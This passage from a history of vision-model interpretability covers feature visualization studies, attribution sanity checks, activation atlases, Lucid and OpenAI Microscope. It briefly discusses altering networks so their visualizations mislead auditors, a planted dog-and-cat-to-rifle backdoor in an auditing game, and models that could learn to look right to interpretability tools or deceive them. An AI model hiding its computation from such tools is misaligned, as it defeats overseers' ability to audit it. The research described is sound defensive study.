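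Participants were right 82% of the time (±4 points) with synthetic references and 92% (±2) with photographs, against 50% for guessing. With photographs they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Channels that Olah and his co-authors had singled out did not score significantly better than random channels, although critics had long suspected that published visualizations looked good because researchers picked the best ones.

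A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between laypeople and people who knew this kind of network. With one reference picture, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. In the condition that repeated the first experiment, the scores were 91% and 72%. The synthetic score was ten points lower than in the first experiment, so its exact value is uncertain, but accuracy was higher with photographs in both experiments.

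One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the questions are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations are supposed to cover how networks behave on natural images. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address the 2017 argument about causes. If a neuron responds to dogs' ears and most of its photographs also show grass, a participant could answer correctly by choosing the picture with grass, without realizing that the neuron responds to ears.

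Comments from reviewers and audiences led the group to run a second study. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested causes more directly. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy, the square was placed to lower the activation as much as possible, and in the other, as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to ears should choose the copy in which the ears are visible, regardless of what else is covered.

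The participants were 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers, who served as experts. Accuracy was about 68% with synthetic reference images and 60% with none. It was 66% to 67% with ordinary photographs, with a mix of synthetic images and photographs, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the important patch. The experts did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers. Always choosing the copy whose main object was still visible gave 63% accuracy without any reference images.

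Photographs lost their advantage when the question was about causes, but synthetic images gained no clear advantage either, though showing causes was supposed to be their strength. The square's fixed size and shape often kept it from covering exactly the part that mattered. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the 2017 claim. Both studies relied on some help from researchers whose work they were testing. Olah clarified points for the first and Schubert supplied technical details for the second, both through Distill's Slack chat.

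*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the task from the 2020 study to collect more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and photographs were still more helpful than synthetic images. Synthetic images helped most with GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which fits the idea that the noise and adversarial examples are related.

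They also made the questions slightly harder for two of the networks by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the most extreme ones in the dataset. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. This seems to me the more troubling finding for both methods, because it suggests that people had learned what activates a unit most strongly but little about its ordinary behaviour.

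### Can the pictures mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether feature visualizations are reliable. They first showed that a person with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations have nothing to do with how its neurons respond to photographs. Altering InceptionV1 this way lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) reports another method that largely preserves accuracy. An outside auditor therefore can't treat the visualizations as proof of what a company's model does.

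Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1, and this test matters more because most networks have not been sabotaged. If a visualization of the category "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons throughout the layers as photographs of cats do. The group measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, so the activations for a synthetic cat resembled those for a photographed cat about as much as the activations for a photographed pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

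The researchers accepted that some mismatch in the early layers is harmless, since a useful diagram doesn't need the textures of a photograph. But they expected the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, to match. They tested only output units, where the correct category is known, so the result is weaker evidence about the hidden neurons that the Circuits thread studied.

They also proved that very little can be inferred about the rest of a function from its maximum. For example, two units could both reach 1 on the same picture and 0 on another, while on nearly all other pictures one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. Perfect visualizations of the two would be identical. Without further knowledge of the unit, the best guaranteed prediction for a new picture is the midpoint, 0.5, which can be calculated from the two extreme values without a visualization. The proof covers neural networks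 in general, and even convex functions. The only guarantees it doesn't rule out are for very simple cases, such as a straight line in one variable.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee that feature visualization is reliable, but the method can still be useful, and researchers rarely have to work from the maximum alone. Geirhos and colleagues themselves call the pictures a useful tool. They recommend them for exploring a network, though not for confirming a hypothesis, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples. The 2017 article had already warned that feature visualization would never give a complete understanding by itself.

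### Repairs, and the method in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 method also works badly on many newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches. Despite the preconditioning, the resulting pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do.

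Their remedy, MACO, works on the Fourier description of a picture, in which each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phase. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over real photographs and optimizes only the phases, which prevents fine noise from building up. In an occlusion test with 174 participants and three networks, people who saw MACO's pictures did better than people who saw pictures from the 2017 method. Those who saw the 2017 method's pictures did not differ significantly from people who saw no pictures. Fel and colleagues cautioned that a realistic picture isn't necessarily a good explanation, since a network's quirks may show up only in unnatural pictures.

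The method in *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a picture until its activations in several layers are distributed similarly to those of real images, instead of maximizing the activation. The real images are photographs of a category or patches that strongly activate a neuron. The method discourages patterns repeated all over the picture, because they would produce too many high values. For hidden neurons, it also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron, to keep out backgrounds that merely occur alongside what the neuron detects.

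They used a ResNet-50 to make pictures of ImageNet categories, then checked how often the ResNet-50 and CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, each identified the intended category.

| Pictures | Identified by ResNet-50 | Identified by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not given | 69.1% |

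In a study with 58 participants, VITAL's pictures were also found easier to interpret. But the method still struggles with complicated spatial arrangements, and its pictures may be recognisable partly because it copies the statistics of photographs. On the 2017 article's scale from free optimization to dataset examples, VITAL is a long way towards dataset examples, which again raises the concern about misleading correlations.

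Many researchers now visualize the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of them active at once. They hope that each feature has a single meaning. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies optimization in the Fourier basis to such features. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, extended the optimization approach to the intermediate layers of convolutional networks and vision transformers.

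Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that no single best picture can describe a feature. They look instead for a whole distribution of pictures q(x) that stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p(x), while reaching a chosen average activation. The solution is:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

Here s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how strongly it counts. At β = 0 the formula gives ordinary images. At β = 1, if two images are equally common, the one with an activation higher by 3 becomes about 20 times as likely as the other. The researchers drew samples with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and tested the approach on the vision model DINOv3. The diffusion model is again a learned prior on which images are natural, but this method accounts more carefully for how much weight the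 prior should get.

Researchers still use the older recipe when they want to avoid such a prior. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used the Fourier basis and decorrelated colours on a model that predicts human brain activity from video. They worried that a GAN might draw a face whether or not a face increased the predicted activation. Without a generator, optimizing for a brain area that responds to faces still produced eyes, noses and jaws in all five runs. The best of these pictures had a predicted activation of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face. In colour, the optimization also added high-frequency texture, so Bladon and Bent used grey pictures for their main comparison.

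## Building Blocks and Activation Atlases, 2018 to 2019

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Distill published on 6 March 2018, combined feature visualization with saliency maps. Feature visualization shows what activates a neuron but not whether the neuron mattered for a given answer, while a saliency map marks places in a photograph without showing what the network detected there. Mordvintsev had built the first demonstrations in 2015, and in early 2017 Olah generalized them and added attribution. Because Olah and Carter were both editors of the journal, Justin Gilmer of Google Brain was acting editor for the paper.

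### One photograph, step by step

One of the article's examples is a photograph of a Labrador retriever and a tiger cat. When GoogLeNet processes it, the layer mixed4d produces 528 activations at each of 14×14 positions, or 103,488 numbers. The article presents them as a cube, with two axes for position and one for the channel. Each column along the channel axis is the activation vector at one position, which a person can't interpret from the raw numbers.

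A semantic dictionary makes the list readable by replacing each channel's number with its feature visualization. The program sorts the channels at a position by activation and shows the pictures for the strongest ones, with a bar for the size of each activation. The accompanying Lucid notebook shows only the top four of the 528 channels. Many of the pictures could be given a name, such as "floppy ear", "snout" or "fur". The team still preferred pictures to words, because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in the ear's droop, its length and what surrounds it, and a single label would not distinguish them.

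The program can also make a single picture for the whole vector at a position. Repeating this at every position gives a grid of 196 small pictures, and scaling each picture by the length of its vector shows where the network responded strongly.

To estimate which detections mattered, the team multiplied each activation by the derivative of a class's logit with respect to that activation. For the activation vector h at position (x, y) and the class c, the attribution is:

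h_xy · ∇logit_c

The gradient here is with respect to h_xy. To illustrate the sums, suppose there are two positions and two channels, where an extra unit of "floppy ear" raises the Labrador logit by 0.4 and an extra unit of "whiskers" lowers it by 0.3.

| | Floppy ear | Whiskers | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 | 1 × −0.3 = −0.3 | 1.7 |
| Right | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 4 × −0.3 = −1.2 | −0.8 |
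| Total for the channel | 2.4 | −1.5 | 0.9 |

The row totals give attribution by position, which is a saliency map for a hidden layer, but they don't separate features such as ears and whiskers. The column totals give attribution by channel without showing whether a feature is on the left or the right.

The article's maps by position cover all 1,000 classes at once, using colours to show different mixtures of classes. The same calculation works between two hidden layers. A reader can click on a channel to see which channels in an earlier layer contributed most to it and which later ones it supported. For the maps by position, the team smoothed the gradient of max pooling and cancelled its checkerboard pattern. This made the maps easier to read, but they no longer show the network's exact derivatives.

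### Non-negative matrix factorization

Keeping both position and channel means looking at tens of thousands of numbers. Many of them rise and fall together, though, so the team looked for groups of neurons that it could treat as units. They used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a table V, with no negative entries, as the product of two smaller tables that also have none:

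V ≈ WH

Each row of H is a group, a fixed mixture of channels. Each row of W gives the amount of every group at one position. The algorithm chooses W and H to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Take three positions and three channels, again with invented numbers:

```
          ear  fur  whiskers
left       4    2      0
middle     2    2      3
right      0    2      6
```

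Two groups reproduce this table exactly. The first is (2, 1, 0), a dog-like mixture of ear and fur, and the second is (0, 1, 3), a cat-like mixture of fur and whiskers. The left position is twice the first group, the middle is the sum of the two groups, and the right is twice the second. Both groups include fur, as they should, since both animals are furry.

If negative numbers were allowed, other answers would fit equally well. One uses the pattern (2, 2, 3) everywhere, adding (2, 0, −3) on the left and subtracting it on the right. But the second pattern means "ears and the opposite of whiskers", which is hard to picture. The constraint also suits ReLU activations, which are never negative. Although the team admitted that it makes the summary less efficient, they said that the groups seemed more independent and meaningful, which they did not measure.

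For mixed4d the table has 196 rows and 528 columns. Six groups need 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers, and the reader sees only six pictures, each with a map of where the group is active. The Lucid notebook for this step orders the groups from left to right in the photograph and prints each one's attribution to two classes:

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 |
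| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 |

The two leftmost groups provide most of the support for "Labrador retriever", and the two rightmost support "tiger cat". The third group counts against both labels.

These groups apply to only one photograph, so each new photograph needs its own factorization. Factoring the table of activations shows what the network detected, while factoring the table of attributions shows what produced the answer. The team also tried to make the groups in one layer compatible with those in the next, but expected someone to find a better way.

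NMF did badly when outside researchers tested it on a harder task. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) looked for directions that describe a whole layer across many images. They built an artificial layer of edge filters that varied in three known ways: frequency, angle and phase. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions and allows negative values, recovered all three. Principal component analysis missed the angle, and NMF found none of them. The researchers suspected that NMF failed because it doesn't allow negative values. Phase runs between two opposites, dark-light and light-dark, which are hard to represent with parts that can only add. The result is weak evidence about how well NMF groups neurons within one photograph, but it is a reason not to treat NMF groups as the network's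 own units.

### A space of possible interfaces

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presents its diagrams as examples from a larger set of possible interfaces. It describes an interface as a set of elements, each of which shows some content (such as activations or attributions) in some style (such as feature visualizations or an ordinary chart). The content belongs to a layer, which the designer can split into neurons, positions, channels or groups. Operations such as filtering then reduce what the reader sees.

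The article's opening diagram, which compares two possible labels for a photograph, is one design in this space. It splits the layer mixed4d into channels, keeps those with high attribution to either label, shows each as a feature visualization, and adds a heatmap when the reader points at one. A designer could create a different interface by changing one choice, such as replacing channels with NMF groups or adding the training photographs that most influenced a detector.

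The scheme is useful for finding combinations that nobody has built, but it doesn't rank them. The article reports no user study testing whether its interfaces help people understand a network.

The team also imagined people giving feedback during training on a model's internal reasons as well as its answers. They saw a danger that the model, rewarded for looking right in the interface, could learn to do so while still computing its answers some other way.

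### How far to trust attribution

The article warned that many attribution methods were unreliable, and that the whole idea might be flawed when inputs interact. For example, if a score equals *a* × *b* and both inputs rise from 0 to 1, one after the other, the second gets all the credit because raising the first leaves the score at 0. The team called this problem path-dependence. Multiplying each input's value by its derivative gives both a credit of 1, which adds up to 2 for a score of 1.

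"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" argued that attribution is reliable between adjacent layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. For more distant layers, it reported that attribution from the output to high-level features was much more consistent than attribution to pixels, but it gave no figures. Its broader defence was that the interfaces did not depend on its particular attribution method and that a better one could replace it. That is true of the design, but the pictures readers saw did depend on the method.

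The main outside test came seven months later, when *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. The work was independent of the March article but came from the same small community. Gilmer had been the article's acting editor, and his co-author Goodfellow had handled *Feature Visualization*.

In the first check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, block by block from the output down, and compared the new saliency maps with the original. They mainly tested Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, which they randomized in 17 stages. If a map stays the same while the network loses everything it learned, the map cannot help find faults in what the network learned. In the second check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorize them, with over 95% accuracy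 on the training set. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Grad-CAM weights each channel's activation map in the last convolutional layer by that channel's average gradient. Guided backpropagation failed. It discards negative gradients as they pass back through each ReLU and produces unusually crisp pictures, but those pictures barely changed as the weights were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, also failed.

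Methods that multiply the gradient by the input, or do something similar, had mixed results. With random weights in several blocks, their maps still showed the outline of a bird. The signs of the values, however, lost all correlation with the original map almost at once. The outline can survive because the input shapes the map, as with handwritten digits. Black background pixels have the value 0, so their product is 0 whatever the gradient is. Only the strokes can have nonzero values, so the map looks like the digit even if the gradient is noise.

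*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also computes attribution by multiplying values by their gradients, but it uses hidden activations instead of pixels. A channel with zero activation gets zero attribution whatever its gradient, so an attribution map can look sensible just because the activations do. Adebayo and colleagues did not test this version. Grad-CAM's success in their tests is somewhat reassuring, since it also combines gradients with hidden activations, but it averages the gradients first.

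They also compared the failed maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network, and found them strikingly similar. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, thought this comparison needed more care, because the maps were only somewhat similar to detected edges and the differences might reflect the model. Even so, the comparison supports the warning against judging a method by how its pictures look. Passing the checks proves little by itself, because a method that returned fresh random noise each time would pass the first one.

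*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave gradients unmodified during the backward pass produced different maps when the model's weights were randomized. This fits the failure of guided backpropagation, which modifies gradients. Randomizing the weights has become a common check for new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it to argue that its maps reflect what the model computes.

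### How an activation atlas works

The 2018 diagrams explained one photograph at a time. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of everything a layer represents, and published *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* in Distill exactly a year after the earlier article. Olah and Schubert were by then at OpenAI, while Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson were at Google. Showing every neuron separately would give an overview of a kind, but neurons rarely act alone. The article compares them to letters, which reveal less about a language than its words do. An atlas shows the combinations that actually occur:

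1. Run one million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1.
2. From each photograph, keep the activation vector at one random position, avoiding the edges.
3. Use UMAP, a method of dimensionality reduction, to place the million vectors on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together.
4. Draw a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
5. Make a feature visualization of each average, and label it with the class that the cell most supports.

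The last step needed a change to the usual objective, which is to maximize the dot product h·v, where v is the direction to visualize and h is the activation vector that the picture produces. A long h can score well even if it points partly away from v. If v = (1, 0), then h = (3, 4) scores 3 and h = (2, 0) scores only 2, though (2, 0) points in exactly the same direction as v. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the vectors. With the first power, the scores become 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and 2 × 1 = 2, so the vector that matches v's direction now scores higher. They also found that rescaling the activation space to even out its variation improved the pictures, though they didn't fully understand why.

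The atlas of mixed4c has a region of animal heads, with fur, legs and feet below it, followed by bare ground, beaches and water. Text is on the other side, with people above it. ImageNet has very few classes for people, so the labels in the people region are for things people use or wear, such as "hammer" and "bow tie". The skin colours there are nearly uniform, which the researchers attributed to the training photographs.

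Atlases of several layers suggest how categories form. The mixed4a atlas has one vague mammal-like area, and by mixed4b people and animals have separated. Sand and water are distinct at mixed4c, and both contribute to the "sandbar" classification. By mixed5b the atlas also shows the two combined.

### Baseballs, sharks and noodles

To compare two classes, the researchers plotted activations by how much more they supported one class than the other. Noodles, for example, favoured "wok" over "frying pan". The plots also exposed confusions. When "snorkel" was compared with "scuba diver", an activation for something round, shiny and metallic favoured "scuba diver" but also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. When "grey whale" was compared with "great white shark", one detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching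 on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

Each confusion led to a prediction that the researchers could test by pasting a small picture into a photograph. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and adding a larger one changed it to "baseball".

They then tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the model's classification to the intended class about 40% of the time. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective size raised this to about 50%. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* gives a success rate of 45% for the noodle patch and up to 93% for other patches.

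This is stronger evidence than most in the early Distill articles, because a person used a picture to predict how the network would behave, and the prediction held. The researchers also pasted in patches of random noise as a control, to check that the patches weren't working merely by covering up the whale or the pan. That control doesn't show that the stitching in particular was responsible, which would have required testing other objects or baseballs without stitches. The researchers also chose which classes to compare, and they said that no such patch can be found for many pairs. Patches that a computer optimizes to fool a network work much more reliably, but these are interesting because people designed them from an understanding of the model.

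OpenAI considered the noodles more worrying than the baseball, although other patches often worked better. Noodles appear more often with woks, so the network had learned a correlation that has nothing to do with the shape of the pan. A model can acquire unfair bias in the same way.

### What averaging hides

Each cell's picture shows the average of its activations, which may not match any of them. If half the activations are (4, 0) and half are (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), which never occurred. Some of the vagueness of the mammal area at mixed4a could come from this averaging instead of from the network. Smaller cells reduce the problem but produce more pictures. The researchers also tried standard clustering algorithms instead of the grid, but thought the resulting pictures were worse.

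Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two also loses a lot of information. Regions that are close in the original space can end up far apart on the map, and different UMAP settings can change the layout. Carter and colleagues traced paths across the atlas along which the number of fruits or people seemed to grow, but cautioned that they had drawn these paths on the flat map, after the reduction to two dimensions. Dey and colleagues cited this loss of information as a reason to look for directions in the full space.

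An atlas also includes only the activations produced by the sampled photographs, so it cannot reveal how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. It doesn't show how a combination breaks down into neurons, or how one layer's combinations produce the next layer's. The researchers said atlases were inadequate for improving models because atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare.

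### Lucid and its successors

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote most of Lucid, the code library behind these articles. Olah and Satyanarayan introduced it on Google's research blog in a March 2018 post also called *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Lucid's notebooks covered the articles' main methods, and one let users reproduce the activation atlas. The notebooks ran in Google's Colab service, which offered a free graphics processor.

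By January 2025, Lucid had 4,683 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 656 copies made by other developers, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. OpenAI used Lucid's methods for Microscope, its website of neuron pictures. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020) also credited OpenAI with releasing Lucid, which Google had released two years earlier.

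Lucid is no longer maintained. It was last changed in February 2023, and its owners have archived the repository, making it read-only. It depended on version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, and the volunteers who maintained Lucid did not update it for version 2. The notebooks worked in Colab with one extra command until Colab dropped support for version 1. Someone outside the project has since made a copy that works with TensorFlow 2. The articles are still readable, but nobody was paid to do the maintenance required for the convenient reproducibility that Distill's editors had promised.

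In May 2020, Lim Swee Kiat adapted the library for PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow, as Lucent. Tom Lieberum developed it further and wrote the documentation. Dey and colleagues made their pictures with it. The latest change recorded on Ecosyste.ms is from March 2025. The repository was not archived that spring, though its description still read "pre-alpha". Another developer has since made a repaired copy, because the original seemed abandoned and no longer worked with Colab's current software. An alternative, torch-dreams, also had changes in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Xplique, an explanations toolbox for TensorFlow 2, offers attribution and feature visualization, with partial support for PyTorch.

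## The Clarity team, Microscope and the thread format, 2018 to 2020

The activation atlases had authors at two companies because Olah had moved to OpenAI and kept working with his former colleagues at Google. IQ.wiki's *Chris Olah* dates the move to 2018. At OpenAI he led a small interpretability group called the Clarity team. By March 2020 it included Ludwig Schubert, a co-author of *Feature Visualization*; Shan Carter, Distill's co-founder; Gabriel Goh, who had written the momentum article; Nick Cammarata; and Michael Petrov. Carter had moved to another organisation by that summer but still co-authored later articles. Chelsea Voss, the first author of *Visualizing Weights*, joined the work later.

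### From pictures of neurons to the weights between them

Until 2018 the group had mostly produced images. A feature visualization suggests what a neuron responds to, but not how the network computes the response. Explaining the computation requires looking at the weights, and in 2018 Olah began trying to explain individual neurons by reading their weights.

In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared a network to a program whose variables have names such as "is_wheel" and "is_car" but question marks in place of definitions. To fill in the definitions, researchers first have to understand the neurons correctly, and then the weights that connect them. For example, a weight of 0.3 from unit 373 in one layer to unit 447 in the next means nothing by itself. If researchers know that unit 373 detects wheels and unit 447 detects cars, they can read the weight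 as part of a rule that a wheel in this position is evidence of a car.

The team now used feature visualizations as variable names, because a picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than "4b:409". This made mistakes about neurons more serious, because if unit 373 responds to any dark circle and not just wheels, the rule about wheels and cars is also wrong.

Olah estimated in the talk that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision, the network's first five layers. Those layers have 1,056 neurons, so if the 80% refers to neurons, the team understood roughly 850 of them and only about a quarter of the rest. Olah proposed that the field take on the challenge of fully understanding one network, which nobody had yet done for a nontrivial network.

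*Zoom In* ends with an account of who did what. Goh extended Olah's first attempts and discovered the first recurring pattern, the use of negative weights to make a neuron more specialized. A negative weight from a similar but unwanted feature can stop a neuron from responding to that feature. Cammarata then traced much larger circuits, studied curve detectors in detail and brought in ideas from systems biology, which studies networks of interacting genes and proteins. Schubert analysed the high-low frequency detectors, which look for fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other. Petrov, Carter, Schubert and Cammarata built the software, and Olah advised the others and wrote most of the essay.

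Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Curve Circuits* that the contributions to different papers were hard to separate because they had done much of the research on curve neurons before deciding how to divide it into articles.

Olah presented the new approach in a keynote at VISxAI 2019, a workshop on using visualization to explain AI, and spoke about it informally at several research centres, including the Redwood Center for Neuroscience. In 2019 the neuroscientist Brian Wandell pressed the team about not using tuning curves, which plot how a cell's response changes as a researcher varies one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line. He also stressed the importance of studying families of neurons. The team later used both ideas in its study of curve detectors.

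### The safety argument and the replies to it

The longest account from this period of why the work might matter for AI safety came from Evan Hubinger, who was outside the team. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) described four ways Olah thought interpretability could reduce the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate, but that not everyone in the community around Distill shared his views on safety.

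The most important of the four was auditing. Before releasing a system, its developers could inspect what it had learned, then discard the system and try again if they found something dangerous. The Clarity team was measuring its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance by making it classify any picture of both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then has to work out what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's errors. The team wanted methods that would find such faults reliably. Hubinger added the condition that the system must not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

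Olah also hoped that researchers, who mostly improved networks by trial and error, would start to design them deliberately, based on an understanding of why a network succeeds or fails. He expected what alarmed them to change too. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but after seeing an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice when nobody had done the analysis.

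*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already proposed the third use, giving feedback on a model's internal reasons during training. The team was also working on "model diffing", a systematic way to compare two models, which could show how a model changes during training. In mid-2020 Goh's work on this was still unpublished.

The last idea was "microscope AI", a name Cammarata had coined. Instead of building an agent that acts in the world, developers would train a model to make predictions, then study its insides to see what it had learned. With a translation system, for example, people would study the linguistic knowledge inside it instead of using it to translate. Olah agreed that agents would probably be more competitive, so he was mostly relying on the other three ideas.

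All of this requires interpretability to keep working as models become more capable. Olah expected very simple models to be easy to understand and somewhat larger ones to be confusing, because they lack the capacity to represent concepts cleanly. He thought that concepts would then become clearer until models reached roughly human performance, and increasingly alien after that. His evidence was that better vision models seemed to have clearer concepts. For example, InceptionV1's seemed clearer than AlexNet's. The 2023 results of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel are evidence against a steady trend toward clearer concepts, though they measured how well people predict activations, which isn't quite what Olah meant by clarity.

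Several people raised doubts in the replies to Hubinger's post. Olah hoped to turn a network into something like readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, that would be faithful to the original. Wei Dai asked what "faithful" could mean, since a network computes with continuous quantities and ordinary code is discrete. Goh answered that people already understand numerical algorithms, and that the readable version should be able to replace the original without losing final accuracy. Researchers could round weights or remove those that made no difference, but the team did not want a mere approximation. This standard was clear but demanding, and the team was still working towards it on a vision model.

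Dai's other worry was that giving feedback on a model's reasoning would amount to programming by nudging, which seemed very inefficient.

Another commenter, Raemon, suggested that partial understanding could be more dangerous than none if it let people build general intelligence but not control it. Olah thought this would not happen soon because the current methods of improving networks were too hard to beat. He gave the example of a cluster of InceptionV1 neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature and all form in one part of the network. Someone who wanted the network to detect curvature better could add neurons there. But while the team was working this out, other researchers had added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

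He accepted that the two goals were linked. When he interviewed machine learning researchers at leading groups about what would make them care about interpretability, nearly all said they wanted it to help them improve their models. The field would therefore probably grow fastest once it also made AI more capable. Steven Byrnes replied that understanding one trained network, which helps safety, is different from understanding why a type of network works well, which mostly helps capabilities. Olah agreed but said that many people expected the first to lead to the second.

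Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, was most concerned about whether anyone could understand powerful systems at all. By then the first Circuits articles had come out, and Filan did not expect their method of inspecting neurons and weights by hand to scale. Filan also wanted to know how the auditors had done in the auditing game, and the Circuits articles contain no results from it. As a test of microscope AI, Filan suggested the board game Go. Players had learned a lot from watching stronger programs, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about the game by looking inside one.

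Olah answered such doubts by saying that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to understand vision models, and that critics now pointed to language, planning or sheer size instead. His complaint that critics had changed their standard is fair, but it isn't evidence that the methods would work in those cases. He also wrote that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism", and that he had hit many dead ends in his first three years or so of trying to understand networks.

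### OpenAI Microscope

In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pictures of the neurons in several well-known vision models. Schubert, Petrov and Carter did most of the work. OpenAI's announcement gives the number of models as eight at the start and nine further down, and news reports also differ between the two. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported that the models included AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet v2, and that the collection contained millions of images.

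A visitor chose a "location", the place in a network to look at, and a "technique", the kind of lens to use, as InfoQ's *Open AI Microscope* (2020) explained. The locations were layers and the units within them. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) described four techniques:

| Technique | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization | an image optimized to activate a unit |
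| DeepDream | an image made with the 2015 method |
| Dataset examples | the pieces of training images that activated a unit most |
| Synthetic tuning | a unit's responses to a series of artificial test patterns |

A visitor could therefore check an optimized picture against real images at once.

Most of this was already possible with Lucid, but generating the pictures was slow. Microscope cut the wait from minutes to seconds, and OpenAI said this speed helped the team discover unexpected features such as the high-low frequency detectors. Outside researchers could also avoid the hundreds of hours on graphics processors that visualizing whole networks could take.

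Every neuron also had its own web address. OpenAI gave the example of a researcher who says that unit 4c:447 is a car detector built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. With links to all three, a sceptical reader could check the pictures immediately and be sure they came from the right network, which mattered because five versions of InceptionV1 were in use. The reader could judge from the pictures whether the three descriptions were plausible, but not whether the weights connected the units as claimed.

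OpenAI called the models "model organisms", after the few species, such as fruit flies and mice, that many biologists study in depth. Studying the same species lets researchers build on one another's findings, but they may also mistake a peculiarity of that species for a general rule. OpenAI wrote on the site, in a passage quoted by Analytics India Magazine, that the main value of Microscope was in providing "persistent, shared artefacts" for comparing the models over the long term. Microscope made it easier to look for the same feature in several networks, though all of them were convolutional image classifiers. The developers also had a practical reason to keep the number of models small. They wrote on the site, in a passage quoted by The Next Web (2020), that even these models had hundreds of thousands of neurons and many quirks, and that getting everything to work smoothly was harder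 than one would expect.

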